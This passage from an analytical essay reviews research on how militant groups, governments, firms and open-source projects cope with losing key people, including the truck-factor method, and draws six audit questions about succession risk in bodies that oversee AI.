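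Stewart, in the same roundtable, doubts that this theory is about terrorist groups. She argues that a group with a bureaucracy and popular support looks more like an insurgent movement that uses terrorism. If she is right, insurgencies should be harder to weaken by removing their leaders. But Johnston studied insurgencies and found that removing their leaders helped governments considerably, which is hard to reconcile with her view.

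### Resignations and expulsions

Price also recorded 95 changes of leader in which the government did not kill or capture anyone. Some leaders resigned, some lost their posts to rivals within the group, and some died naturally or in accidents. Others accepted a ceasefire and entered politics.

A group was 7.2 times as likely to end in the year the state killed or captured its leader, 5.8 times as likely in the year members forced the leader out, and 4.7 times as likely in the year the leader resigned. Price's tests could not distinguish these figures from one another. With the same assumed baseline hazard of 6 percent, a group whose leader resigned would have about a 25 percent chance of ending that year.

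This is probably more relevant to AI oversight than the results on killing, because departures there are usually of this kind. But the figures may exaggerate the effect of a resignation. Leaders have good reason to leave a group that is already failing, and a leader who signs a ceasefire may be deliberately closing the group down. In those cases, the departure results from the group's decline or is part of its ending. Price concluded that governments could weaken groups by encouraging internal disputes, but that follows only if the departures themselves did the damage.

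### How groups weaken and split

The most direct effect of losing a leader is losing the leader's skills. Rohana Wijeweera planned the operations of the JVP, a communist movement that rose against the Sri Lankan government in 1971 and again in 1987. According to Johnston, after Wijeweera's capture in each conflict, his commanders failed to carry out his plans and the government soon defeated them. The JVP survived the first defeat, however, and Wijeweera was again in charge when it rose in 1987.

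The evidence does not settle whether killing or capturing a leader damages a group more. If lost skill were all that mattered, the two should have similar effects. Price found no reliable difference between them, but in Johnston's data, killing a leader raised the government's chance of victory by about 37 percentage points, while capture raised it by only 7, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Some scholars expect capture to work better because prisoners can give up information. Italian police used intelligence from captured leaders of the Red Brigades to dismantle what remained of the group.

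A group may also have a capable successor whom its members won't follow. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, a leader of West Germany's Red Army Faction, the next generation may have been better organisers, but Price writes that they lacked his ideological standing. Rivalries between managers and ideologues divided the group. Al-Qaeda took about six weeks to name Ayman al-Zawahiri, a long-serving deputy, to replace Osama bin Laden. Price thought the delay strange for a group that knew its leader was the United States' main target.

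When no successor is widely accepted, factions may leave and form their own groups. This splintering can weaken the original organisation without making the public safer. It also makes groups harder to count, because a dataset may record that an organisation has ended while its former members continue under new names.

### Revenge and loss of restraint

Killing a leader can give followers a reason to retaliate. Jordan cites the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, which led to four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people. Johnston doubts that such martyrdom effects are common. He notes that governments often find leaders through informers among their own followers, which suggests that some of these leaders are less popular than the theory requires, and that militants usually calculate before they act. Jordan answers that a few people can carry out a reprisal, and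 that a calculating group may want to retaliate quickly to show that it still can.

Both positions are compatible with Johnston's averages. Attacks could fall after most removals even if removing a few popular leaders provoked terrible reprisals. The danger would then depend on which leader a government removes, and an average over dozens of cases is little help with that decision.

Violence can also rise without any desire for revenge if the dead leader had been restraining subordinates, perhaps to avoid losing support over attacks on civilians. The political scientist Max Abrahms told Metz (2026), in *Israel is rapidly killing Iran's top leaders*, that attacks on civilians rise sharply after targeted killings, citing data from Afghanistan, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories. Abrahms expects more extreme tactics when a group loses a leader who favours restraint and has influence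 over subordinates.

This explanation makes a narrower prediction than martyrdom does. Civilians should be in more danger after the death of a leader who had been restraining the group, but not after the death of one who had ordered attacks on them. Johnston's count of attacks doesn't test this, because it combines attacks on soldiers and civilians.

### Drug cartels

Price expected cartels to survive decapitation because the money to be made at the top attracts new leaders. He cites a leaked 2010 US Customs and Border Protection report that found removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. He also cites Victor Hyder, who thought that killing Pablo Escobar, head of Colombia's Medellín cartel, in 1993 had "made things worse". In his Belfer Center policy brief, *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, Price writes that removing kingpins has little effect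 on the flow of drugs into the United States and often leads to more drugs, more cartels and more violence.

The comparison between cartels and terrorist groups is imperfect because Price measured whether terrorist groups survived, but for cartels he mostly cites what happened to the drug trade. A cartel could collapse while its customers bought from a competitor, so a steady flow of cocaine does not show that the cartel survived losing its leader.

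Violence is a better measure of how removing a leader affects the public. Brian O'Neill, a former US intelligence officer, summarises recent research on Latin American criminal organisations in the Miami Herald's *The war in Iran*. When a state targets the leaders of these organisations, violence often rises for a while, including fighting with government forces, even if the organisation suffers real damage. Price's point about money may help to explain this. A lucrative post attracts many candidates, but succession capacity also requires a rule for choosing among them that the members accept. Without one, the candidates have a reason to fight.

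In February 2026 Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Reprisals quickly followed, with blockades and arson in several states, and the violence killed 25 members of the National Guard. O'Neill describes the cartel's main operations and networks as largely intact afterwards.

Those first attacks show that the cartel could still hit back at the state without its leader. They reveal less about the succession, because a struggle for control might show up later, as killings between factions or the loss of territory to rivals. An organisation can carry on its routine business and still split when its commanders disagree about who is in charge.

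### Hezbollah and Hamas since 2024

In 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah in Lebanon for more than thirty years, and nearly all of his deputies. Hezbollah suffered other major losses that year, but Metz reports that it resumed missile and drone attacks on Israel within days of the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Israel has also killed nearly all the planners of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, yet in March 2026 Hamas still controlled half of Gaza and had not disarmed.

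Jordan's theory predicts that both organisations would survive. They have long histories, support in their communities and a religious ideology, and she had already used Hamas to show how a bureaucracy and social services protect a group that keeps losing leaders. Their survival is also consistent with Price's work, because both were well over twenty years old, an age at which he expected losing a leader to have little or no effect. Taken literally, his formula implies that losing a leader helps a group survive after about thirty years, though this probably results more from fitting a straight line to the data than from how old militant groups behave.

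The two cases are a better test of the belief that killing enough leaders will bring such a group down. Removing one person leaves the deputies to take over, whereas Hezbollah lost most of its deputies as well and could still organise attacks. The losses may still have made it worse at planning, recruiting or controlling its members, which rocket attacks alone don't reveal. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, told Metz that these killings don't by themselves greatly change a group's ability to attack, but that weakening an enemy still matters to Israel.

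Hezbollah's earlier history also shows why it matters who takes over. When Israel killed the group's leader, Abbas Musawi, in 1992, Nasrallah replaced him. Under Nasrallah, Hezbollah became the most powerful armed group in the region and fought Israel to a stalemate in 2006. Nobody can know whether Musawi would have done as well, but a government that removes a leader has little control over whether the next one will be more capable.

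## Governments after losing their leaders

Unlike some militant groups, states rarely disappear after losing a leader, so the more useful question is who holds power afterwards and under what rules.

### Assassinations of autocrats and democrats

Jones and Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders. They found that autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one, and that later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow lawful procedures. In democracies, neither measure differed between successful and failed attempts.

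A decade after an attempt, countries where the autocrat had died were 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies. The gap had largely faded by twenty years, although leadership changes in the second decade were still 21 percentage points more likely to be lawful.

Jones and Olken explain the contrast by how much each kind of leader can decide alone. Voters can remove an elected president, and a legislature and courts can block much of what the president wants. The next president faces the same limits, so the system depends less on who holds the office. An autocrat faces few such limits and can rewrite the rules, so replacing the autocrat may change the rules too.

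However, their main measure classes every country as either a democracy or an autocracy, so it records no change when one dictator replaces another, even if the new one has entirely different supporters. It also ignores policy, which can depend on one person even in a democracy. Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki give an ancient example in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026). When Pericles died of plague in 429 BC, Athens kept its democracy and elected a new leader. But nobody else had the standing to maintain his unpopular strategy of avoiding land battles with Sparta, and the city drifted into riskier campaigns.

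Assassinations of leaders also seemed to affect wars already under way. In conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, escalation was 33 percentage points more likely after a successful assassination attempt than after a failed one. In larger wars, fighting was 25 percentage points less likely to continue if the attempt succeeded. Both estimates are only borderline statistically significant. Success had no detectable effect on whether new wars started.

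None of this makes assassination a dependable route to democracy, because failed attempts are more common and may push the other way. Suppose that the 13 points consist of a 10-point rise in the chance of democracy after a success and a 3-point fall after a failure. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average effect of an attempt is

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.25,

or a quarter of a percentage point. The split is invented, but it fits Jones and Olken's conclusion that attempts make politics less predictable without moving it far in either direction on average.

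### Dictators who die in office

Jones and Olken found that autocrats' deaths from natural causes or accidents also made institutional change more likely, but the effect was much smaller and appeared only under the most extreme autocrats. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They summarise the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), where "regime" means the group in power and its rules for governing.

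| | Natural death in office | Other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87 percent | 43 percent |
| Regime intact five years later | 76 percent | 32 percent |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6 percent | 32 percent |
| Share of fallen regimes that became democracies | 30 percent | 46 percent |

The chance that a leader's death led quickly to democracy was about 4 percent, or roughly three of the 79 cases, compared with about 26 percent for other exits. Each percentage is the share of regimes that fell within a year multiplied by the share of those that became democracies.

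The comparison doesn't show that a natural death protects a regime. A successful revolt often ends the regime as well as the leader's rule, so in many of the cases in the right-hand column, the leader's exit and the regime's collapse were the same event. The leaders who died in office had also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others. Their allies had been content to keep them for a long time, and still had jobs and privileges to protect after the leader's death.

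Frantz and Kendall-Taylor think this shared interest is why elites usually rally around a successor. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution required power to pass to the chairman of the Senate. Powerful people agreed to give it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, instead, and the system carried on.

Institutions still helped dictatorships survive. When the leader died, 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6 percent of those with strong parties or other institutions. Dependence on one person therefore made collapse more than three times as likely, but most personalised regimes survived.

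### Leaders removed by foreign powers

The case is different when a foreign power kills or ousts a leader, because it usually wants the next government to behave differently. The political scientist Alexander Downes has counted about 120 forced removals of foreign leaders between 1816 and 2011, nearly a third of them by the United States. According to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*, a third of these removals were followed by civil war within ten years. Some of those countries might have had civil wars anyway, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the removals. But Downes (2021), in *Catastrophic Success*, concludes that imposed regime change makes civil war more likely.

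Foreign-imposed regime change also tends to disappoint the country that imposes it. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke (2016) found that most such changes either failed to reduce the likelihood of military disputes between the two states or increased it. They describe this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party relies on another with different interests. The foreign power wants the new leader to follow its wishes, while the leader wants to stay in office. Obeying the foreign power angers people at home, who may force a change of course or install someone hostile. Their example is Zaire, where Rwanda replaced Mobutu Sese Seko with Laurent-Désiré Kabila. Their later article *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, written before the US raid on Caracas, reports that nearly half of externally imposed leaders eventually lost power by force.

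Removing the leader doesn't usually bring democracy either. In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten examined every case of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. On average, the targeted countries became little more democratic than similar countries where no one had intervened. Interventions that removed the leader but left the institutions in place were the least likely to bring democracy. Interventions that built new institutions did better, but only in countries with favourable conditions, such as a developed economy or earlier experience of democracy.

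This seems to conflict with Jones and Olken's finding about autocrats. Part of the explanation may be who controls the succession. In their data, 59 percent of attempts were by a lone attacker, who could kill a leader but had little say in choosing the next one. A foreign government often has a say, and may prefer a cooperative autocrat to an unpredictable election. The baselines also differ, because the failed attempts that Jones and Olken use for comparison may have made autocracies more repressive.

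### Bombing leaders as a form of coercion

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has spent three decades studying whether air forces can bring down governments. In *The Air Power Illusion*, he explains that strikes on leaders and infrastructure are supposed to cause political collapse by paralysing the government's command over its forces. He argues that no modern regime has fallen solely because of bombing. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*, he said of attempts to topple regimes with air power alone that "it has never worked".

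The 1991 air war against Iraq opened with a well-known attempt at decapitation. The planners hoped to cut Saddam Hussein's government off from its means of control, so that it would either fall or have to leave Kuwait. Miller's *Decapitation strikes* quotes Pape's verdict that the strategy "failed completely".

Attempts to topple a government by attacking its leaders are most likely to fail at the step from a damaged leadership to a revolt or coup. Downes and O'Rourke argue that soldiers are unlikely to overthrow their government while fighting a foreign enemy, and that civilians can hardly organise a revolution while avoiding bombs. The Stimson Center (2026) adds that people tend to unite against an attacker even when they fear and despise their own rulers.

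Pape's "never" applies only to bombing alone, so it leaves out Libya in 2011, where NATO intervened in support of rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. The record therefore shows that bombing needs someone on the ground to take advantage of it, which is a narrower claim than saying that striking leaders achieves nothing. Pape grants that decapitation often works tactically, because it kills the intended people, but argues that it fails to achieve its political purpose.

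### Three conditions for collapse

Toprani and Prochnicki try to identify when killing a leader could bring down a regime. They propose that three things must coincide:

- Authority is concentrated, so that other institutions depend on the leader to coordinate them.
- Elite commitment is weakening, so that the people who control soldiers, police and money no longer have good reasons of their own to keep the system going.
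- Succession capacity is missing, so that no tested way exists to pass authority to someone else.

Severe military pressure makes collapse more likely, and so does having somebody ready to exploit the opening.

Nazi Germany is Toprani and Prochnicki's only clear example of a government that collapsed because it lost its leader. The army, the SS and the party's regional bosses competed for access to Hitler and had little independent authority. By 1944, some officers had concluded that he was leading Germany to destruction, and his designated successor, Hermann Göring, had little credibility. Resistance collapsed almost immediately after Hitler killed himself in April 1945. By contrast, the Soviet Communist Party survived Stalin's death in 1953 and the Chinese party survived Mao's, because both had institutions and officials with a stake in the system.

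These cases are thin evidence for a theory of decapitation. Stalin and Mao died naturally, and Hitler killed himself when Allied armies had already overrun most of Germany, so the war would have ended soon whether or not he lived. The German plot of July 1944 would have been a better test, but the bomb failed to kill Hitler. The plotters had also prepared an alternative government and a plan to use the Reserve Army against the SS, so even if they had succeeded, it would have been hard to separate the effects of the killing from those of the coup.

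The 79 deaths in office provide a broader test of the three conditions. Personalised regimes collapsed more often, as the first condition predicts. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor also found more instability where there had been recent coups or protests, which may indicate weakening commitment, and where no party, army or royal family could manage the succession. These findings are consistent with all three conditions, but the conditions are hard to separate because a strong ruling party spreads authority, gives its members a reason to stay loyal and supplies the next leader. A natural death in peacetime also puts less strain on a government than an assassination during a war.

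Toprani and Prochnicki say that the three conditions can be observed in advance. This is true of a succession rule but less true of loyalty, since officials who are thinking of deserting have good reason to hide it. The conditions are more useful for explaining why most regimes survive than for predicting which one will fall.

### Iran after Ali Khamenei

The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior figures in the opening days of their 2026 war on the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that barely an hour after the first strikes, President Donald Trump told Iranians in a video, "Now is the time to seize control of your destiny." No revolution followed, and in May 2026 Toprani and Prochnicki wrote that the clerical regime and the Revolutionary Guards, the force created to protect it, were still in power.

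Iran had prepared for such an attack for two decades. Its planners had watched Saddam Hussein's centralised command collapse in 2003. In 2005 the Guards adopted a "mosaic defence", and in 2008 they reorganised into 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence and supply lines. The national leadership has also given each commander pre-delegated authority, or advance permission to carry out certain operations in an emergency. A provincial commander who loses contact with Tehran can therefore keep fighting without waiting for orders.

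This arrangement removes a single point of failure, but commanders who can act without new orders are harder to restrain. The same break in communications that makes delegation useful could also prevent them from hearing that the government has agreed to stop. The size of that danger depends on how narrowly the advance orders define an emergency.

The provincial commands could keep the Guards fighting, but only the Assembly of Experts could choose a new supreme leader, and the post soon went to Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Toprani and Prochnicki point out that the supreme leader had served less as the system's sole centre than as an arbiter among the Guards, the regular army, clerical networks and other power centres. Those institutions could operate without him, and the people running them stood to lose a great deal if the system fell.

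Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, considers the Guards' growing power more important than the choice of a new leader. In mid-March, US intelligence judged that the regime would probably survive for the time being, weakened but more hardline, with the Guards having more control. Two months later, Toprani and Prochnicki still thought it unclear how much authority Mojtaba Khamenei had over the Guards.

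Iran fits the three conditions well because authority was spread out, the elite had reasons to stay loyal and a succession procedure existed. But Toprani and Prochnicki developed the framework after seeing the result, so Iran illustrates the framework more than it tests it. A few months is also a short time for judging survival. Of the regimes whose dictators died naturally, 13 percent had fallen after one year and 24 percent after five.

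### Venezuela after Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States struck targets in Caracas with about 150 aircraft while special forces and CIA operatives seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* (2026) reports that both pleaded not guilty in a New York court two days later. The European Union Agency for Asylum's *Aftermath of US intervention* (2026) reports that at least 47 members of the Venezuelan security forces and 32 Cuban military personnel died.

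Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim president within days. She first condemned the raid and then said she would work with the United States. Venezuelan law required an election within thirty days, but Trump dismissed the idea. He said the United States would "run" the country until it was ready for a transition, and his energy secretary announced that the US government would oversee Venezuelan oil sales indefinitely.

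Washington did not install the opposition, although outside observers widely believed its candidate, Edmundo González, had won the 2024 presidential election. Most of Maduro's senior allies kept their positions. Rodríguez's brother Jorge still led the National Assembly, and Diosdado Cabello, whom the United States had indicted, remained interior minister. In March Rodríguez replaced the long-serving defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, and several senior commanders. The new minister, Gustavo González López, had run an intelligence service implicated in repression. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Limits of Leadership Decapitation*, Ron MacCammon, a retired US Special Forces colonel, calls the result "decapitation without dismantlement". He reads the reshuffle as a real shift in the balance of power that avoided directly challenging Cabello.

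The government's foreign and economic policies changed much faster. The CIA's director visited Caracas on 15 January, and the two countries restored diplomatic relations in March. Washington eased sanctions but took control of oil revenue through a fund. By May, oil exports had reached 1.25 million barrels a day, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to Open Magazine's *Venezuela After Maduro* (2026).

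Some of the change in oil policy might have come through a deal with Maduro, without his removal. Downes and O'Rourke note that in 2025 he had offered to open all existing and future oil and gold projects to American companies and to redirect exports from China to the United States. The raid brought in a successor who had seen what could happen to a president who resisted, and it gave the United States control over much of the government's income.

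Political freedom grew, but unevenly. By late February the government said an amnesty had freed nearly 2,200 people or lifted legal restrictions on them. In a survey cited by the EUAA, 52 percent thought civil liberties had expanded since the intervention and 30 percent thought they had shrunk. But the human rights group Foro Penal still counted 391 political prisoners on 14 August. In April Cabello said elections would take place "when the time is right", and in mid-August there was still no timetable. At the end of September an op-ed by Daniel DePetris, listed by the think tank Defense Priorities, carried a headline saying that Venezuela "has bent to U.S. will".

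Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Venezuela has not held an election because its leaders are resisting one or because the US government is indifferent. Downes and O'Rourke's principal-agent problem suggests resistance. Rodríguez needs to satisfy the Americans, but she also needs the men who command the security services, and all of them could lose their positions in a free vote. Elliott Abrams, a former US envoy for Venezuela, suggests indifference. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Trump wanted the regime to accept his demands, especially on oil, and that the regime would keep running the country. On that view, Rodríguez was giving the US government most of what it wanted.

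Venezuela's government made large concessions after the country's president was removed, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that removing a leader never works as coercion. The case does not contradict Pape, because the United States used ground forces, a naval blockade and control of oil money as well as air strikes. Foreign policy analysts generally reserve the term "regime change" for a transformation of the institutions of power, as distinct from new policies or personnel (Fortune, 2026). By that definition, Venezuela's new president and policies do not amount to regime change.

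### Continuity, internal shifts and outside direction

Uzbekistan, Iran and Venezuela all count as survivals if survival means only that the regime lasted. Uzbekistan had the most continuity, at least in the first two months after Karimov's death, because the same elite kept power and chose one of its own to succeed him. In Iran the office of supreme leader survived, but power moved towards an armed organisation within the system. In Venezuela much of the old elite stayed, but a foreign government gained influence over what it did.

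An observer who looks too early may mistake an internal shift for continuity. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Communist Party stayed in charge, and the transfer of power caused little bloodshed. Within three years, however, Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, reversed major policies and released prisoners. Job titles would have shown little of this at first. An observer would have learned more by tracking who could appoint and dismiss officials and whose orders the security services obeyed.

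Outside direction of a government shows in who controls its money and whose approval it needs before it acts. This direction can be partial. By holding Venezuela's oil revenue, Washington can block much of what the government wants to do, just as an outsider who controls every member of a cut set can block a committee. Washington has less power to make the security services free a prisoner or to get an honest election held, because both require the cooperation of people such as Cabello.

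Whether a change of this kind counts as a takeover depends on who should be in control. The Guards were already part of Iran's system. Its designers may have intended them to gain power in a war, or their rise may have reduced the supreme leader to a figurehead. Foreign control of Venezuela's revenue is easier to classify as a takeover, though Maduro's own claim to the presidency rested on an election he had probably lost.

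## Companies after losing key people, and what carries over to AI oversight

AI companies and government agencies look more like ordinary firms than like militant groups or dictatorships. Ordinary firms are also easier to study, because executives' illnesses and accidents mostly don't depend on how the company is doing. This reduces the risk of selection bias when researchers compare firms that lost an executive with similar firms that did not.

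### Chief executives

In the working paper *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) used Danish company accounts and civil records to identify 1,015 chief executives who died in office. After a death, the firm's operating return on assets (its yearly operating profit as a share of what it owns) fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to its industry. The average was about 8 percent, so the firms lost roughly a fifth of their profitability. From the third year after the death, they were about as profitable as other firms again. The researchers could not separate sudden deaths from expected ones, which a firm can prepare for, so sudden deaths may reduce profitability by more than this.

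A death also brings in a new chief executive, who may be better or worse than the old one. Hospital stays avoid that complication because the same person usually comes back. In a later paper with the same title, Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) studied 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of the average. This effect reflects more than ten days' absence, because people stay away from work for much longer than they stay in hospital. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay.

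A failing company might make its chief executive ill, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and the result held. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. The effect of a chief executive's absence was large in family firms and firms without a board, where presumably fewer people could make decisions in their place.

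Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) conclude in *Good and Bad CEOs* that many chief executives reduce shareholder value, and that the deaths of old chief executives tend to increase it.

### Founders and early employees

Founders are harder to replace. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) matched 205 Norwegian firms whose founder and majority owner had died with similar firms founded in the same year, between 1999 and 2007. A founder's death reduced survival by about 25 percent. It also doubled the chance of bankruptcy, so heirs choosing to close the business cannot explain the whole effect. The firms showed no sign of recovering four or five years later.

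The damage was smaller in firms more than seven years old, but later results suggest that age offers less protection than this implied. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and reports that sales fell by about 60 percent on average in larger startups. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, firms more than eight years old still suffered a major setback.

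Becker and Hvide found that a chief executive's death did much more harm to a young firm if that person had founded it. The disruption that any sudden change at the top might cause therefore explains at most part of the harm from a founder's death.

Early employees can matter too. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* describes a comparison of 25,000 American startups that lost a founder or early employee with 25,000 similar startups that did not. Employment fell by 15 percent and revenue by 31 percent, and some of the damage lasted at least a decade. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* separates early employees from founders. Losing an employee who joined in the first year reduced a firm's size for at least ten years, while losing one who joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. A search for the people an AI safety team depends on should therefore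 include its first recruits as well as its head.

### Inventors and scientists

When a member dies, a team loses, among other things, its experience of working together. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, identified 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and followed both sets of co-inventors. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower.

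Inventors at the same employer who had never shared a patent with the deceased patented slightly more afterward, so general disruption at the company probably did not cause the collaborators' losses. The effect was largest among close collaborators, and the value of a partnership grew with each joint project. A capable deputy who has rarely worked with the rest of the team starts without that value.

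Similar losses occur in science. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found that after 112 eminent scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. MIT News reports that the decline appeared only several years after the death. If oversight weakens as slowly, an auditor who visits three months after a safety chief leaves may find nothing wrong.

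Losing a key person may benefit others. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field and outsiders published markedly more.

### The truck factor

Software developers use the truck factor, or bus factor, to measure how much a project depends on a few people. It is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave the project in serious trouble. The name comes from a grim joke about those developers being hit by a truck.

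Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from the record of who changed which file. For each file, every developer gets a score of

3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC).

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it five times. Ana scores 5.46 and Ben scores 3.34, which is 61 percent of Ana's score, so only Ana counts as an author.

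The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor. If Ana is the only author of four files out of ten, Ben of three, Chloe of two and Dan of one, removing Ana leaves six files with an author, and then removing Ben leaves three. The truck factor is therefore 2, and Ana and Ben form a cut set. When files have several authors, this method may not find the smallest cut set.

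Among 133 popular projects, 65 percent had a truck factor of 1 or 2. When the researchers asked developers whether losing the people named would cause trouble, 53 percent of the clear answers were yes, at least in part. The truck factor depends heavily on which files the program counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included installation recipes contributed by users, and 2 without them. An auditor could similarly overcount by including everyone who has ever sat in on a safety review, rather than only those who could run one.

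*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 1,932 popular projects and found that 57 percent had a truck factor of 1. In 315 projects (16 percent), all the core developers had left. New core developers revived 128 of these (41 percent). In 86 percent of the revivals, only one new core developer took over, so the project still had a single point of failure.

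The researchers also surveyed 33 of the people who took over. Just over half of those who explained their motives said they had been using the software themselves. Successors need access to the project's main repository, where its official code is kept, but five described difficulty getting it, in some cases because the previous maintainers were absent.

Less popular projects seem to fare worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. Almost 90 percent had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27 percent of those attracted a new core developer. Popularity probably explains part of the difference, and the definitions may too. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still contributing at least a year after that developer's last change. A project where all work stopped when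 its only developer left would not count as abandoned, so their 41 percent recovery rate looks optimistic.

*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) warns that treating one person's several accounts as different people makes a project look less dependent on that person. A newer problem is that developers may submit AI-written code they do not know well enough to maintain. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) recalculated the truck factors of 24 projects under five assumptions about the use of AI. Of the 120 results, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell. Similarly, a safety reviewer who signs an assessment drafted by AI may be unable to explain it when a colleague leaves.

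### Six questions for an auditor

The findings on armed groups, governments, firms and software projects lead to six questions about any body that oversees AI. In the table below, "well supported" means sound comparisons in more than one kind of organisation support the same conclusion. "Suggestive" means the evidence is mixed or indirect. "Only an analogy" means nobody has measured the effect in a setting close enough to oversight. No one has yet tested any of the six on AI oversight bodies.

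| Question | Grade | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How old is it? | Suggestive | When it began, and how long its members have worked together |
| Does authority belong to the office or to the person? | Well supported | Whether an acting head can do everything the head can, and whether others comply |
| Is the knowledge written down? | Suggestive | Whether a newcomer can complete a review using the documents |
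| Would the staff carry on? | Only an analogy | Who would be likely to leave with the head, and why |
| Has a succession ever taken place? | Suggestive | What happened at the last handover or long absence |
| Who gains if it fails? | Only an analogy | Whether a missing decision lets a release go ahead |

Age gets a middling grade because the evidence conflicts. Older militant groups withstood a loss better in Price's data, as did older firms in the first Norwegian study. Avelino and colleagues found that the software projects that survived losing their core developers were younger at the time of the loss, but Nourry and colleagues found that they were older. Age may matter only because it gives an organisation time to develop routines. Most AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, so age rarely distinguishes strong ones from weak ones.

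The evidence is strongest on whether authority belongs to the office or to the person holding it. Assassinations changed the institutions of autocracies but not of democracies, and founders' deaths hurt firms more than the deaths of other chief executives. But the formal powers of an office don't fully determine how much losing its holder matters. *Powerful Independent Directors* reports that the sudden death of a well-connected independent director, a board member without other ties to the company, significantly reduced shareholder value. The deaths of other independent directors, who held the same office, did not.

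*Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists* (Ewens and Sosyura, 2023) studied investors who sat on startup boards. When one died, the startup's chance of failing within three years rose by 6.7 percentage points, from an average of 31 percent, even though the investment firm filled the seat. The replacement had the same vote but lacked the original investor's reputation and contacts. A safety chief who wins arguments because they have the chief executive's trust has similar authority, which a successor may not inherit.

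The evidence that written knowledge helps is mostly opinion. Developers most often named documentation when Avelino and colleagues asked how a project could withstand losing its main authors. One project that had lost its only core developer credited its documentation and its willingness to teach newcomers. The research on inventors shows the limit of this remedy, since a manual can't replace years of working together.

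Weak commitment among the elite is one of the three proposed conditions for a regime's collapse, but officials who stay loyal to protect their privileges are a poor model for safety staff. The volunteers who rescued software projects often needed the software. Safety researchers who joined because they trusted a particular leader might resign together if that leader left. None of these studies measured commitment beforehand, so they can't show whether it predicts who stays.

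A company run by someone other than its founder has usually replaced its leader before, which may be one reason it copes better with a leader's death. But founders may also have rarer skills, and the Norwegian comparison can't separate the two explanations. The Danish hospital stays show that even a temporary absence can reveal dependence on a leader, so an auditor can look at which decisions stalled when the head was last on leave.

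The evidence on who gains from a loss is the least applicable to oversight, because the outsiders who published more after a scientist's death had not caused it. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) describes a more comparable danger, in which malicious actors exploit the gap left when an exhausted maintainer leaves a software project. In AI oversight, who gains from a vacancy on the safety committee depends on the default rule. If a release can go ahead when the committee fails to meet, managers who want the release gain from the vacancy. If the release needs the committee's consent, they have a reason to fill the seat quickly, though perhaps with someone compliant.

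### Measuring a refusal

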